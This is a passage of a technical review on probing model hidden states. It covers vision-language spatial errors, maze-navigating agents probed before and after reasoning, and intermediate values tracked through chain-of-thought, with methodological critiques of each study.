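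### When the relation is readable and the answer is wrong

In *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language models, in which an image encoder turns a picture into vectors and a language model processes these together with a question. The pictures showed two objects, such as a sphere and a cube, and the question asked whether one was to the left of, to the right of, in front of or behind the other. To rule out formatting problems, they studied questions that the models could answer in a slightly different form. Some models always chose correctly between "left" and "right" but switched to "behind" when it was added as a third option.

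The researchers searched nine open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, for clear examples of this failure. They defined a case as a fixed combination of model, image set, true relation, competing option and added option. They tested every order of the options and counted an image as correct only if the model was right in all of them. They kept a case if accuracy was 100% with two options and fell by at least 80 percentage points with three. This left 55 cases in seven models. The researchers selected these cases for being extreme, so the cases can be used to study how such errors arise but not to estimate how common they are.

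Adding the spatial word as a third option lowered accuracy by 97.8 points, whereas adding an irrelevant word ("quartz", "violin" or "lantern") lowered it by 16.7 points on average, so the number of options was not the main problem. When the only options were the true relation and the spatial word, accuracy was 16.3%.

#### Probing the errors

Ma and colleagues then tested whether the models had lost the true relation. For each model and layer, they trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, using 800 questions that the model had answered correctly, 200 for each relation. They tested the probes on 7,443 questions where the model had chosen the added option, and did not divide images of the same scene between the training and test sets.

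At each model's best layer, the probes identified the true relation in 99.8% of these errors on average across the seven models, with a low of 98.5%. Accuracy was above 92% at the first layer and stayed near its maximum through almost the whole model, without the late decline that An and colleagues found. The researchers picked each best layer by its score on the test questions, which matters little when nearly all layers score this high. *SpatialProbe* (2026) instead chose layers by cross-validation on the training data, then tested on 1,062 separate questions.

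Two controls support the result. Probes trained on shuffled labels fitted 99.1% of them but identified the true relation in 24.5% of held-out questions, about the 25% expected by chance. The researchers also replaced every picture with a blank one and trained new probes. These scored 13.7%, so the wording of the question could not explain the original result.

The blank-image score is below chance, probably because the test set contains only questions the models answered wrongly. A word that a model favours may often be the right answer in the training questions, which the models answered correctly, but it is always wrong in the test questions. Consistent with this, the blank-image probes gave the added option a higher probability than the true relation on average. The probes with access to the picture therefore succeeded even though the wording of the question made the wrong answer more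 likely.

The experiment does not show whether the model converts the layout of the picture into a concept such as "left". The scenes are artificial, and the second object always stands at the same distance from the first in one of four directions, so a probe could succeed by reading the layout alone. Ma and colleagues describe the probe as a test of what information the model retains, not of what it uses.

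#### Exchanging hidden states

To find out where the answer changes, the researchers paired a two-option prompt that the model answered correctly with a matching three-option prompt that it got wrong. They copied the complete hidden state at the last token from one run to the other, one layer at a time. Copying from the two-option run to the three-option run corrected wrong answers, and from about 60% of the model's depth onward it corrected all of them. Copying in the other direction made correct answers wrong, but only from about 64% depth. When the state was copied earlier than that, later layers could still use information about the options from earlier tokens to recover the right answer.

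The exchange shows where the model makes its decision, but not that it uses the spatial relation to make it. The copied state also contains everything else at that token, including any preference for an answer letter, and such a preference alone could correct the answer. Together, the exchange and the probe results do show that the relation was readable both before and after the model settled on the wrong option.

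Ma and colleagues traced the source of the error in one small model, InternVL2-1B. At layer 5, zeroing 100 of the 896 numbers at the added option's token raised accuracy from zero to more than 80%. After layer 13, even zeroing all 896 no longer helped. In a separate case, patching the added option's token worked up to layer 12, while patching the last token worked from layer 14. The misleading signal seems to move from the option to the last token between layers 12 and 14.

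Fine-tuning gives further evidence that the image encoder did not cause the errors. The researchers froze the encoder and fine-tuned only the language model, on pictures of a single pair of objects that did not appear in the test images. Accuracy on the selected cases with three options rose from 2.2% to 91.7%, and accuracy with two options stayed at 99.9%.

### Perceptual and cognitive failure

In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) call a wrong answer a *perceptual failure* if a linear probe cannot read the needed fact from the model's last layer, and a *cognitive failure* if it can. The errors that Ma and colleagues selected are cognitive failures by this definition.

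The researchers used a driving simulator to create traffic scenes that differed in only one way, such as which of a truck's blinkers was on. They tested five small models, one of them in two versions, on scenes from a town that did not appear in the probes' training data. The table compares some of the models' accuracies, in per cent, with those of probes on the last token's final hidden state. Chance accuracy is 50%. Objects were 5 metres away, except in the side-of-the-road task, where they were 10 metres away.

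| Question | Model | Model's answer | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which blinker is on? | InternVL3.5 | 50.0 | 99.9 |
| Which blinker is on? | Ovis2.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Which side of the road is the pedestrian on? | DriveFusionQA | 63.0 | 99.0 |
| Which way is the bicycle moving? | VST-RL | 38.0 | 87.0 |
| Which way is the pedestrian walking? | Ovis2.5 | 50.0 | 64.9 |

InternVL3.5's failure on the blinkers is cognitive, while Ovis2.5's failure on the pedestrian's direction is largely perceptual. The bicycle result falls between the two, since the probe was far more accurate than the model but still often wrong. Each question had 100 test images, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points.

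At the last layer, after the final normalisation, the model computes each token's score as a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. The difference between the scores for "left" and "right" is also a weighted sum, so information encoded nonlinearly at this point cannot help the model choose between these two tokens. If no linear probe could read the direction here, the model could not reliably give the right answer. A low score from one trained probe is weaker evidence, because the probe may have had too little training data.

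#### How averaging hid the blinkers

To trace the information through the image encoder, the researchers first averaged the hidden states over all patches of the picture. They report the results as chance-corrected accuracy:

corrected accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

On this scale, guessing scores 0% and a perfect probe scores 100%. The score for the blinkers stayed close to zero throughout the image encoder. At short distances, it jumped from about 10% to 90% within one or two middle layers of the language model, as if the information had first appeared there.

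Theodoridis and colleagues then averaged the left and right parts of the picture separately. Probes on Ovis2.5's image encoder reached about 85% for trucks 5 metres away. The encoder had preserved the information in the arrangement of the patches, and averaging over the whole picture had removed it. For trucks 20 metres away or more, the encoder seems to have retained too little information for the language model to recover the answer.

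#### Why a model might ignore a readable fact

InternVL3.5 would get an accuracy of exactly 50% if it always named the same blinker. The correct blinker might influence the options' scores, but never enough to overcome a fixed preference for one of them, as in Ravulapalli and Chadha's counterexample, where one option always scored higher.

The researchers suggest that competition between similar tokens is another cause. A vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens contains many variants of words such as "yes" and "none", and these can take probability away from the expected answer. A simple classifier that read the scores of a few selected tokens often closed most of the gap between the model and the probe. But competition is probably not the whole explanation, because some of the selected tokens, including a Chinese phrase for "deputy director", had no obvious connection to the question. InternVL3.5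 also stayed at 50.0% on the blinkers when the researchers reworded the prompt and compared only the probabilities of "left" and "right".

Probes can also read a fact that has little influence on a model's output. The researchers added the probes' directions to the models' hidden states while the models described a scene. In most models, this often had the intended effect, such as removing a pedestrian from the description. In DriveFusionQA, a model fine-tuned for driving, it changed the described number of pedestrians in only 3 of 38 usable cases, although probes could read the count well. The researchers did not search for the best layer or token to modify, so other settings might have worked better.

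### What a single pass leaves open

None of these experiments can show whether a model retains a fact over a thousand tokens of its own reasoning. The decline in the late layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct does not rule out retention, because later tokens can attend to the middle layers, where relative position was most readable.

A high probe score at every layer also doesn't guarantee that the model will retain the information. Ma and colleagues probed the last token of a short prompt, with the picture and the question still close by. In a long chain of thought, the model also has to find the relevant fact among everything it has written since. However, An and colleagues suggest that written reasoning stabilises spatial information by putting intermediate positions into words, although they tested only immediate answers.

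Li and colleagues' Othello study includes one comparison over time, which groups squares by how many moves had passed since their contents last changed. Medium-sized nonlinear probes did best on contents that had been in place for a while, and worse on very recent or very old ones. The researchers interpret the decline for old contents as forgetting. But a square can remain unchanged for 40 moves only late in a game, so the decline might instead reflect how late positions differ from early ones. The network also received the moves as input and wrote no reasoning of its own.

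## Grid-world agents probed before and after reasoning

Two studies from 2026 probed GPT-OSS-20B before and after its written reasoning as it navigated text mazes. Both found that the maze or the agent's position was harder to decode afterwards. The studies share four authors, and the second adapted the first one's task, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent results would be.

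### A decoded map

Arghal and colleagues placed the agent in grids of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells, ranging from open rooms to dense mazes. At each step the model saw the whole grid, reasoned at its "low" effort setting and chose one of four moves. The researchers took hidden states from layers 7, 15 and 23 before and after the reasoning, each time at the same three formatting tokens: a marker that ends a message, a marker that starts one, and the word "assistant".

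Their probe took a hidden state and the coordinates of one cell, and labeled that cell as agent, goal, wall, open or padding. The padding label covers the area outside smaller grids, so one probe can work for every grid size. The researchers applied the probe to each cell and kept the most likely label, which gave them a picture of the whole grid that they call a cognitive map. Layer 15 gave the most accurate maps before reasoning, so they used it for most of their results.

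The term "cognitive map" comes from research on animal navigation, where it means more than a decodable layout. An and colleagues point out that biological cognitive maps support several kinds of spatial computation through one shared representation, whereas the features they found in language models were largely specific to one kind of puzzle. Other researchers use the term for a map the model writes. *Theory of Space* (2026), for example, asks models exploring a space to output a map of the objects they have seen. A written map can differ from a decoded one because the model can consult its whole context while writing.

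On 11-by-11 grids, a nonlinear probe with one hidden layer of 1,024 units labelled 75.7% of cells correctly and a linear probe labelled 39.1%, according to the paper. The conference poster chart by Arghal and colleagues appears to give 74.7% and 31.6% for that size, and 39.1% for the linear probe on 15-by-15 grids. The nonlinear probe is much more accurate in both versions, but as the discussion of probe capacity explained, a linear probe with this input would fail even if the agent's position were linearly readable. The map results, including the drop in accuracy after reasoning, therefore concern what a nonlinear probe can recover.

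### The fall from 75% to 60%

After reasoning, the nonlinear probe's overall accuracy dropped from about 75% to 60%. The poster breaks this down by type of cell. Recall is the share of cells of a given type that the probe labels correctly, and precision is the share of cells with a given label that deserve it. The figures, in per cent, are:

| Cell | Recall before | Recall after | Precision before | Precision after |
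|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 68 | 68 | 87 | 75 |
| Open | 81 | 51 | 74 | 72 |
| Agent | 85 | 55 | 21 | 5 |
| Goal | 83 | 56 | 15 | 4 |

Each grid has one agent, so recall divided by precision gives the average number of cells that the probe labels "agent". This average is about 4 before reasoning and 11 after. The average number of cells labeled "goal" rises from about 5.5 to 14. The probe was therefore imprecise about both locations before reasoning and much less precise afterward.

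The figures before reasoning match those for 11-by-11 grids. The agent and the goal are 2 of the 121 cells in such a grid, so mislabeling them could lower overall accuracy by at most 1.7 points. Most of the 15-point fall must come from open cells. If about half the cells are open, as the table implies, the probe mislabels roughly 18 more of them per grid after reasoning. The 15 or so additional "agent" and "goal" labels would account for most of these errors.

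The probe's training may have encouraged such labels. An example command in Arghal and colleagues' published code balances the classes within each trajectory. This makes agent cells far more common in the training data than in a real grid, so a probe trained this way will overuse the agent label in uncertain cases.

Recall for walls may have stayed at 68% because many walls are in predictable positions. In the prompts' example grids, the outer ring consists of walls. On an 11-by-11 grid, that ring has 40 cells, which a probe could label from the coordinates and grid size alone. A baseline without the hidden state would show how much of the map comes from such regularities.

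Some or all of the fall may also reflect a change in how the model encodes the map, since the paper does not state that the researchers refitted the map probe after reasoning. The published code has separate commands for training and evaluation, so they could have either refitted the probe or reused the original one.

### Distance to the goal and the next moves

Arghal and colleagues trained probes on hidden states from before and after reasoning to predict the distance to the goal, measured as the length of the shortest route. They found no clear decline in performance. The linear probe's R² rose from 0.42 to 0.47, and its average error fell from 3.40 to 3.13 steps. The nonlinear probe's average error also fell, from 3.16 to 2.67 steps, but so did its R², from 0.40 to 0.36. Average error and R² can fall together because R² squares the errors, which gives large misses more weight. Routes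 tend to be longer on larger grids, so part of these scores may reflect information about grid size.

The researchers also trained a decoder to predict the agent's next ten moves from three hidden states. It predicted all ten at once, because a decoder that predicted them one by one could use its own first guesses to construct a plausible route even if the hidden states contained no such plan. They measured prefix accuracy, the share of test trajectories in which the first N predicted moves all matched the agent's actual moves.

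For the next move alone, the accuracy of the best decoder, which had two layers, rose from 41.5% before reasoning to 66.5% after it. The advantage lasted through four moves, and from five moves onward the hidden states from before reasoning gave better predictions. With a four-layer decoder, accuracy on the next move rose only from 40.3% to 53.9%, and the states from before reasoning were already better at four moves, with 13% accuracy compared with 9% after reasoning.

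Some of the rise for the next move is expected. The model samples its reasoning, so there may be no settled move to decode before it starts. Afterwards it has chosen a move and may have written it down. The longer plans pose a different problem. The model gets a new prompt and reasons again before each later move, so it doesn't need to represent the fifth move while it outputs the first.

The evidence for a loss of longer plans is also weak. At five moves, the four-layer decoder was right for about 18 of the 300 test trajectories (6%) before reasoning and 9 (3%) after. Both rates are far above the chance rate of 0.25⁵, or 0.1%, but that rate assumes the four moves are equally likely at every step, and real routes often continue in the same direction.

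### Do the moves fit the decoded map?

Arghal and colleagues also used the decoded maps to study why the agent makes mistakes. They placed the agent and the goal in their most likely cells, worked out the best moves on the decoded map, and compared them with the agent's actual moves. Depending on grid size, 42% to 74% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the decoded map. The researchers conclude that a substantial share of the agent's failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

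This needs a baseline because some bad moves will look good by chance on a slightly wrong map, especially where two of the four directions lead towards the goal. The agent's mistakes also fitted the decoded map less often than its moves overall at every grid size. On 7-by-7 grids, 48.3% of the mistakes were correct on the decoded map, compared with 90.1% of all moves.

The reverse comparison, in an appendix, suggests that the agent often had better information than the decoded map. Moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right on the true grid 86.6% of the time for 7-by-7 grids and 61.1% for 15-by-15 grids. The maps came from hidden states before reasoning, and the agent could consult the prompt again before it moved.

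### One maze, 142 states

Okcu and colleagues trained a nonlinear probe for the agent's position and separate linear probes for whether it held the key and whether the door was open. They used 3,194 decisions from 200 attempts at one maze with 142 possible states, and no state appeared in both the training and test sets. The paper's notation gives each readout region its own probe, which implies that the researchers fitted new probes after reasoning.

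On the 762 held-out decisions, every measure declined:

| Measure | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Exact position | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Position within one step | 95.5% | 60.8% |
| Position within two steps | 99.0% | 83.5% |
| Key possession | 100.0% | 89.5% |
| Door open | 100.0% | 88.6% |

The approximate position remained readable in most cases. The decline for the key and the door shows that the trend does not depend on nonlinear probes. However, the paper doesn't report how often the agent held the key, so it is unclear how much better 89.5% is than always guessing the same answer.

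The probe may have scored perfectly for the key before reasoning because it read a word that the model had just processed. The prompt states whether the agent is carrying the key, and in the version that Arghal and colleagues published for their own key-and-door mazes, this statement is the last line, only a few tokens before the readout site. After reasoning, the same word was a median of 1,480 tokens back.

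### The belief-action gap

If the model knows less about its position after reasoning, one might expect its moves to fit its beliefs less well. Okcu and colleagues found the opposite. They treat the probes' probabilities for the 142 states as the agent's belief, and estimate what the agent values from its choices. The second step is called inverse reinforcement learning. It assigns each state a value g, so that moves to highly valued states are the likeliest:

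p(a | s) ∝ exp(g(T(s, a)))

where T(s, a) is the state that action a leads to from state s. The belief-action gap is the expected value that the agent gives up by choosing action a instead of the best single action under its belief:

R = max over a′ of E[g(T(s, a′))] − E[g(T(s, a))]

Here E is the average over states, weighted by the belief. A separate quantity, the value of perfect information, measures how much the agent could gain by learning its true state before choosing:

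I = E[max over a′ of g(T(s, a′))] − max over a′ of E[g(T(s, a′))]

The expected regret is the sum of R and I. In an example the researchers constructed, the agent goes right, which has an expected value of 2.47. Going up has an expected value of 3.95, and an agent that knew its state could expect 5.34. The gap is therefore 1.48 (3.95 − 2.47), the value of perfect information is 1.39 (5.34 − 3.95), and the regret is 2.87.

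The measured averages were:

| Quantity | All decisions, before | All decisions, after | Held-out, before | Held-out, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |

Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes the model's actions more consistent with its beliefs but doesn't make those beliefs more precise. However, a less precise belief can shrink the gap even if the action stays the same. Suppose the agent is in one of two cells. Going up is worth 1 in the first cell, going left is worth 1 in the second, and every other action is worth 0. The agent goes down. If the probe assigns all the probability to the first cell, the gap is 1. If it assigns equal probability to both cells, the best single action has an expected value of 0.5,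 so the gap is only 0.5, and the other half of the regret counts as the value of perfect information.

The held-out results resemble this example. The gap fell by 0.117, but the value of perfect information rose by 0.088 and regret hardly changed. Over all decisions, regret fell by 0.099, so there is probably some real improvement too.

Besides the belief, the actions and the values fitted to them also differ between the two stages. For the "before" stage, the researchers forced the agent to act without any reasoning and fitted a separate value model to those actions. That model predicted only 29.2% of held-out actions, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four, while the model fitted to actions after reasoning predicted 45.2%. A gap measured against the "before" values is therefore difficult to interpret, because those values hardly predict the agent's behaviour.

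### Commitment and the model's own reports

Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model's reasoning at up to 80 points per decision to find out when its choice of move became fixed. At each point they appended text that forced an immediate answer and recorded the probabilities of the four moves. They define action commitment as the earliest point after which the most probable move never changes. In 1,276 decisions, the median commitment came 49% of the way through the reasoning, after the most probable move had changed an average of six times. The probability of the eventual move rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter.

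Commitment in this sense can be identified only in hindsight. Even when the model gave its eventual move a probability above 0.9, there was an 8.9% chance that its preference would still change. Because the rise is gradual, there may also be no single moment of decision.

The researchers then asked the model about its situation at successive points in the reasoning. Six questions covered whether there was a wall on each side of the agent, whether it held the key and whether the door was open. Among the 45 decisions with answers from both before and after commitment, average accuracy went from 82.8% to 83.0%. The answers became slightly more certain, with average entropy falling from 0.392 to 0.336 bits.

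The model rarely corrected a belief when its preferred move changed. The preferred move changed 682 times, and any of the six answers switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases. In 66 of the 161 changes from an optimal move to a worse one, the model answered all six questions correctly both before and after. In three further cases, it walked into a wall that it correctly reported when asked.

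The stable reports are compatible with the falling probe scores because the reports measure what the model can work out when asked, while the probe measures what a few hidden states contain without a question. The questions in this part of the study did not include the agent's position. Each question came with the current grid and the reasoning so far, so the model could look up the answer.

For 15 decisions, the researchers compared the model's reports of whether each of the four neighbouring cells was blocked with what could be decoded from the original hidden states. The reports were always right. Decoding was right 85% of the time before reasoning and 88% after, averaged over the four directions. The sample is very small, but it shows no sign of a decline in decoding accuracy for a fact that bears directly on the next move.

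### Does reasoning discard the map?

Both studies can be read as showing that the model builds a map, uses it to choose a move and then discards it. Arghal and colleagues more cautiously describe a shift from general features of the environment to the information needed to choose an action. That account fits their finding that the next move became easier to decode after reasoning, while distance to the goal stayed about as easy to decode. But the map result may have come from a probe trained at one stage and applied at the other, whereas the researchers trained distance probes at both stages. This difference in training could partly explain why the map seemed to fade and the distance did not.

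Several features of the published designs could also explain the fall. The points below are inferences from those designs, not findings that either team reports.

The grid remains in the prompt, where the model can attend to it until it answers. Arghal and colleagues' agent made an optimal move 84.1% of the time on 11-by-11 grids and 98.7% of the time in key-and-door mazes, so it evidently had enough information to navigate. A lower probe score at the end of the reasoning therefore does not show that the map was unavailable to the model.

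The two readout sites also lie at very different distances from the grid. In the published prompts the grid comes last or almost last, so the first site closely follows it. There, even the layers that attend to only 128 tokens can reach many of the grid's tokens, but by the end of a typical trace they can't reach any. In the random networks of Rubin and colleagues, probe accuracy fell with distance even though the source was intact, and the same could happen here regardless of what the intervening text says. Researchers could test this by replacing the reasoning with unrelated text of the same length. If probe accuracy for position fell just as much, the content of the reasoning would not be responsible.

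The model's later text may add to the effect. Okcu and colleagues report that 68% of sentences before commitment described the environment, compared with 29% afterwards. The median decision continued for another 524 tokens after commitment, so the final tokens often follow a long passage with less description of the layout.

Sampling also makes probing harder after reasoning, because repeated visits to a maze state give identical hidden states before reasoning but varied ones after it. Averaging the later hidden states over all visits to the same maze state would make the comparison fairer by removing much of the variation between traces. Okcu and colleagues already compute such averages for their value model. If a position probe recovered its accuracy on these averages, that would show that the later hidden states still contain the position, obscured by whatever else the model had written.

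All these figures are also imprecise because they come from only about 28 held-out states, with an average of 27 decisions each. The drop in accuracy for key possession amounts to about 80 decisions, about as many as three states contain, so it could reflect a general decline or errors concentrated in a few states.

Each study covers some of the other's weaknesses. Arghal and colleagues read the same three formatting tokens at both stages, so differences in the final words of the reasoning can't directly explain their result. Okcu and colleagues read varying words but apparently refitted their probes, so their result is unlikely to come from a change of format that a new probe can learn. The position therefore plausibly becomes harder to read near the end of the reasoning. Neither study can settle whether the model has discarded the position, because the grid stays in view.

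### When the evidence leaves the context

Arghal and colleagues also tried a version that required memory, in which fog hid the cells the agent had not yet come near. GPT-OSS-20B walked into walls, retraced its steps and headed for known dead ends, even with its full history in the conversation. The stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking also backtracked needlessly. They dropped this version because they could not tell a lack of ability from a failure to pursue the goal.

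*Seeking in Space* (Liu, Li and colleagues, November 2026) is a benchmark that tests what happens when the evidence is no longer available. Vision-language models explored photographs of real rooms and then answered questions about where objects were. A model could take up to 40 steps, but its context kept only the first photograph, the eight most recent ones and a written record of its movements.

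At the end of each episode, the researchers asked two models to give the position of every object mentioned in the questions, if they knew it. They call this a cognitive-map probe, but it is a question to the model, not a classifier trained on hidden states. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra gave these answers:

| Object | Number | Gave a position | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen, photograph still in context | 736 | 91.4% | 0.42 m |
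| Seen, photograph removed | 171 | 14.6% | 1.42 m |
| Never seen | 82 | 18.3% | 1.93 m |

Once an object's photographs were removed, Terra gave a position for it about as rarely as for an object it had never seen. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 gave positions for 47.2% of the objects whose photographs were removed, but its median error was 2.06 metres.

A model may refuse to answer even when it retains some information, because models differ in how readily they guess. Terra was cautious throughout the benchmark and correctly declined 84.1% of the questions that had no answer. But the few positions it gave for removed objects were poor, with only 52% in the correct quadrant relative to the starting point, compared with 83.1% for objects still in context.

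Liu and colleagues also directly tested the effect of removing photographs. They took a random 40-step walk through each scene and showed the models either every photograph from it or only the first and the last eight. Terra's score fell from 61.4% with all the photographs to 37.8% with the shortened set, while Claude Opus 5.5's fell much less, from 70.1% to 61.7%. The equivalent maze test would delete the grid from the context partway through the reasoning and check whether the model could still find its way.

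## Probes at every step of written reasoning

Probes used only before and after the reasoning may miss values that the model needs briefly, such as the subtotals of a long bill, each of which it uses for only a line or two. Probing at many steps shows when a value first becomes decodable, how long it stays decodable and whether it returns when a later step needs it. But the more the model has written, the more a probe can decode from the text alone.

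### When a probe reads the text

After the model writes "B = 5", a probe at the token "5" only has to recognise a digit, and a probe a few tokens later may be reading a copy that attention carried forward.

The simplest remedy is to read the hidden state just before the model writes the value. However, the model's scores for the next token are weighted sums of the final hidden state, so a linear probe can find the digit the model is about to write by using the same weights. A high probe score one token before the result is therefore expected if the model is accurate. Probe scores at earlier tokens or in lower layers are more informative.

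Researchers can also mask the value by having the model write a placeholder, though the model may reason worse without the value written out. Or they can leave the text alone and compare the probe with a text-only baseline that receives everything the model has written so far.

### When sub-answers first become decodable

In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) gave language models small arithmetic problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, C = 4 + 5; A = ?". Three worked examples showed the models how to copy the equations they needed, write "B = 5", substitute that value and finish with "A = 6". All problems of one kind had the same layout, so the reasoning traces lined up token by token.

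The researchers trained a separate linear probe for every token, layer and variable. They used 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 for testing, and no sum such as 2 + 3 occurred in both sets. They then looked for the first token at which the probe for any layer passed 90% accuracy. For Qwen2.5-7B, the best accuracies in per cent were:

| Variable | Operations needed | Before reasoning | During reasoning |
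|---|---|---|---|
| B, in a simpler problem that states its value | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 1 | 47.7 | 100 |
| A | 2 | 17.2 | 100 |
| C, not needed for the answer | 1 | 43.7 | 23.7 |

Linear probes could not find A before the model began to write. In a version of the problem without C, the probe for B first passed 90% at token 16 of the reasoning, and the model wrote B's value at token 17. We would expect the probe to succeed at that point, because the model almost always answers correctly. The more important result is that the probes did not pass 90% during the prompt in any of the nine models tested, which had 3 to 34 billion parameters. Kudo and colleagues conclude that the models compute their answers as they write.

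Even the 47.7% for B before the reasoning may not reflect the model's own arithmetic, because a linear probe can add. If the hidden state encodes two numbers linearly, their sum s is also a linear function of the state. A probe can then give each digit k the score

2ks − k² = s² − (k − s)²

which is highest when k equals s. Keeping the sums in the training and test sets apart stops a probe from memorising that 2 + 3 is 5, but not from adding. Some of the problems use subtraction, which amounts to multiplying the second number by −1. A linear probe can't carry out that multiplication, so it might get only some of the problems right. It fits this explanation that B and C scored about the same before the reasoning, although the model needed only B.

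Kudo and colleagues also replaced hidden states with those from another problem. In Qwen2.5-7B, replacing the states of the prompt's equation for B had almost no effect on the value the model wrote for B, but replacing the states of the equation's copy in the reasoning changed it. In most other model families, the prompt's equation had a weak influence on that value.

### Values that come and go

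Chun and colleagues followed intermediate results through a much longer computation. They used 256 logical expressions, each with 31 operators nested five levels deep. A shorter expression of the same kind is "((True and False) or (True xor True))". Each operator is a node in a tree, and its inputs are either constants or the results of two child nodes. Ministral 3 8B Reasoning worked through the nodes in numbered steps and got 254 of the 256 final answers right. Without written steps, it got 59% right. The researchers took readings at the header, "Logic:" and "Result:" markers in each step.

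#### Manifold capacity

A probe's score depends on training choices such as regularisation, so Chun and colleagues added a measure that needs no training. For one node and one marker, they took the 256 hidden states xᵢ and gave each a label yᵢ, +1 if the node was true and −1 if it was false. Multiplying each state by its label reverses the states of the false examples. The set V contains every point that one can reach by adding non-negative multiples of the resulting vectors, which makes it a cone with its tip at the origin. The researchers drew random vectors t from a Gaussian distribution, found the nearest point to each in the cone, Π(t), and calculated

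N* = average of ‖Π(t)‖²

α = 2 / N*

N* is roughly how many randomly chosen dimensions one must keep for a linear boundary to still separate the true examples from the false ones. The manifold capacity, α, is higher when N* is lower. If N* is ten, the capacity is 0.2. For 256 linearly independent states with random labels, N* averages 128, which gives a capacity of about 0.016.

A probe can pick out the single best direction, but capacity depends on how well the fact can be read from a random selection of dimensions. If the fact lies along one direction and the states vary widely in others, a probe may read it perfectly even though capacity is low.

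#### Two peaks

At layer 20, a node's capacity peaked just before the model wrote its result, then fell back almost to the baseline. It rose again, less sharply, when the model computed the parent node. Probe accuracy also peaked as the model solved the node, but it stayed above 90% while the model worked through the next two nodes. The rise in capacity began in layers 13 to 15 and spread to the other layers by the "Result:" marker. Afterwards, only the early layers kept some of the increase.

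Chun and colleagues saw the same pattern in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B. They also saw it in their task about applicants' eligibility, even when Ministral wrote its reasoning in free prose and its final-answer accuracy dropped to 83%.

The first peak is partly expected, because the model is about to write the value. The second could have a similar cause, because the line about a parent's logic normally repeats the children's values. The researchers therefore had the model name the children without their values and, in a stricter version, write fifteen asterisks in place of the whole expression. The children's capacity still rose. On the eligibility task, Ministral got all 256 answers right when the logic of the group steps was masked.

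However, the children's results were still in the text at the steps where the model had solved them. In the unmasked runs, a child's capacity was higher when the parent's step attended more strongly to the child's result (a correlation of 0.72 for direct children). This suggests that the model fetched the value from the earlier step rather than carrying it from token to token.

A child's value also correlates with its parent's. If the children's values are independent and balanced and the three operators are equally common, parent and child agree two-thirds of the time. A state that separates true parents from false ones will therefore partly separate the children too. If this correlation were the whole explanation, the directions for the left and right child should point roughly the same way, but Chun and colleagues found an angle of slightly more than 90 degrees between them.

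#### Retention and readiness

Chun and colleagues interpret high probe accuracy as *retention*, meaning that the hidden state still encodes the value, and high capacity as *readiness*, meaning that the value is arranged so the model can compute with it. They suggest that the model moves old results out of the directions it is currently using so they don't interfere with the next step. As evidence, they found that the direction separating a node's true and false cases when the model solved it was mostly at right angles to the direction when the model recalled it. A probe trained when the model solves a node would probably fail when applied at recall, even though the value is still there.

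The distinction is useful, but low capacity does not show that the model cannot use a value. The model's own weights are trained, just as a probe's are, so a later layer can learn to read one particular direction even if the state varies widely in other directions. High probe accuracy is also ambiguous, because once "Result: True" is in the text, a simple text search would find the value every time. The probe's 90% accuracy over the next two nodes may therefore reflect nearby words that attention is still passing on. No experiment in the paper suppresses the capacity peaks to see whether the model then makes mistakes. The researchers note that they tested only small and medium-sized models on problems with a fixed tree structure, and that capacity would miss values encoded nonlinearly.

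### A bracket count that the text already states

*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* reports that linear probes recovered the number of open brackets from Gemma-2-9B's hidden states with 82.0% accuracy, yet the model's accuracy on the bracket-matching task was 0.0%. The paper concludes that Gemma encodes the right information but fails to turn it into an answer.

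Text leakage is a simpler explanation for the probe's score. The reasoning steps read like "Seen '{', stack depth is 2", and the probe takes its input from the end of the step, just after the number. A program that returned the last number in each step would be right every time, so the probe's 82% is not impressive.

The model also has to name the next closing bracket, and as in Jiang's experiments, depth alone doesn't show which kind of bracket is open. An accuracy of exactly zero is worse than guessing among a few kinds of bracket, so the problem may be in how the model formatted its answers or how the researchers scored them. The researchers report keeping only samples with correct final answers, but Gemma, with 0.0% accuracy, would have had none.

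The probing experiment was small, with 100 traces per task and 80% of the probe's data used for training. The study reports neither a control task nor how often each depth occurred. Depth is partly predictable from the step number, since the first opening bracket always gives a depth of one, and position in a trace is itself decodable, as *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* showed. Other models had similar probe scores but did much better on the task:

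| Model | Depth probe | Bracket task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 81.1% | 47.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.9% | 64.4% |

### Final answers that are readable early

Boppana and colleagues compared their multi-token probe with the text. They gave multiple-choice questions to DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B and tried to predict each model's final choice from successively longer initial portions of its reasoning. They also forced the model to answer immediately, as Okcu and colleagues did to find the point of action commitment in the maze. To test the text alone, they asked another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether the reasoning so far had reached a final answer.

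The results depended on the benchmark. On MMLU, which tests mainly recall, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final choice well from the start, while the text monitor did so only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the slopes of the probe's and the monitor's accuracy over the trace differed by 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast between benchmarks was weaker for GPT-OSS-120B, with slope differences of 0.435 and 0.227.

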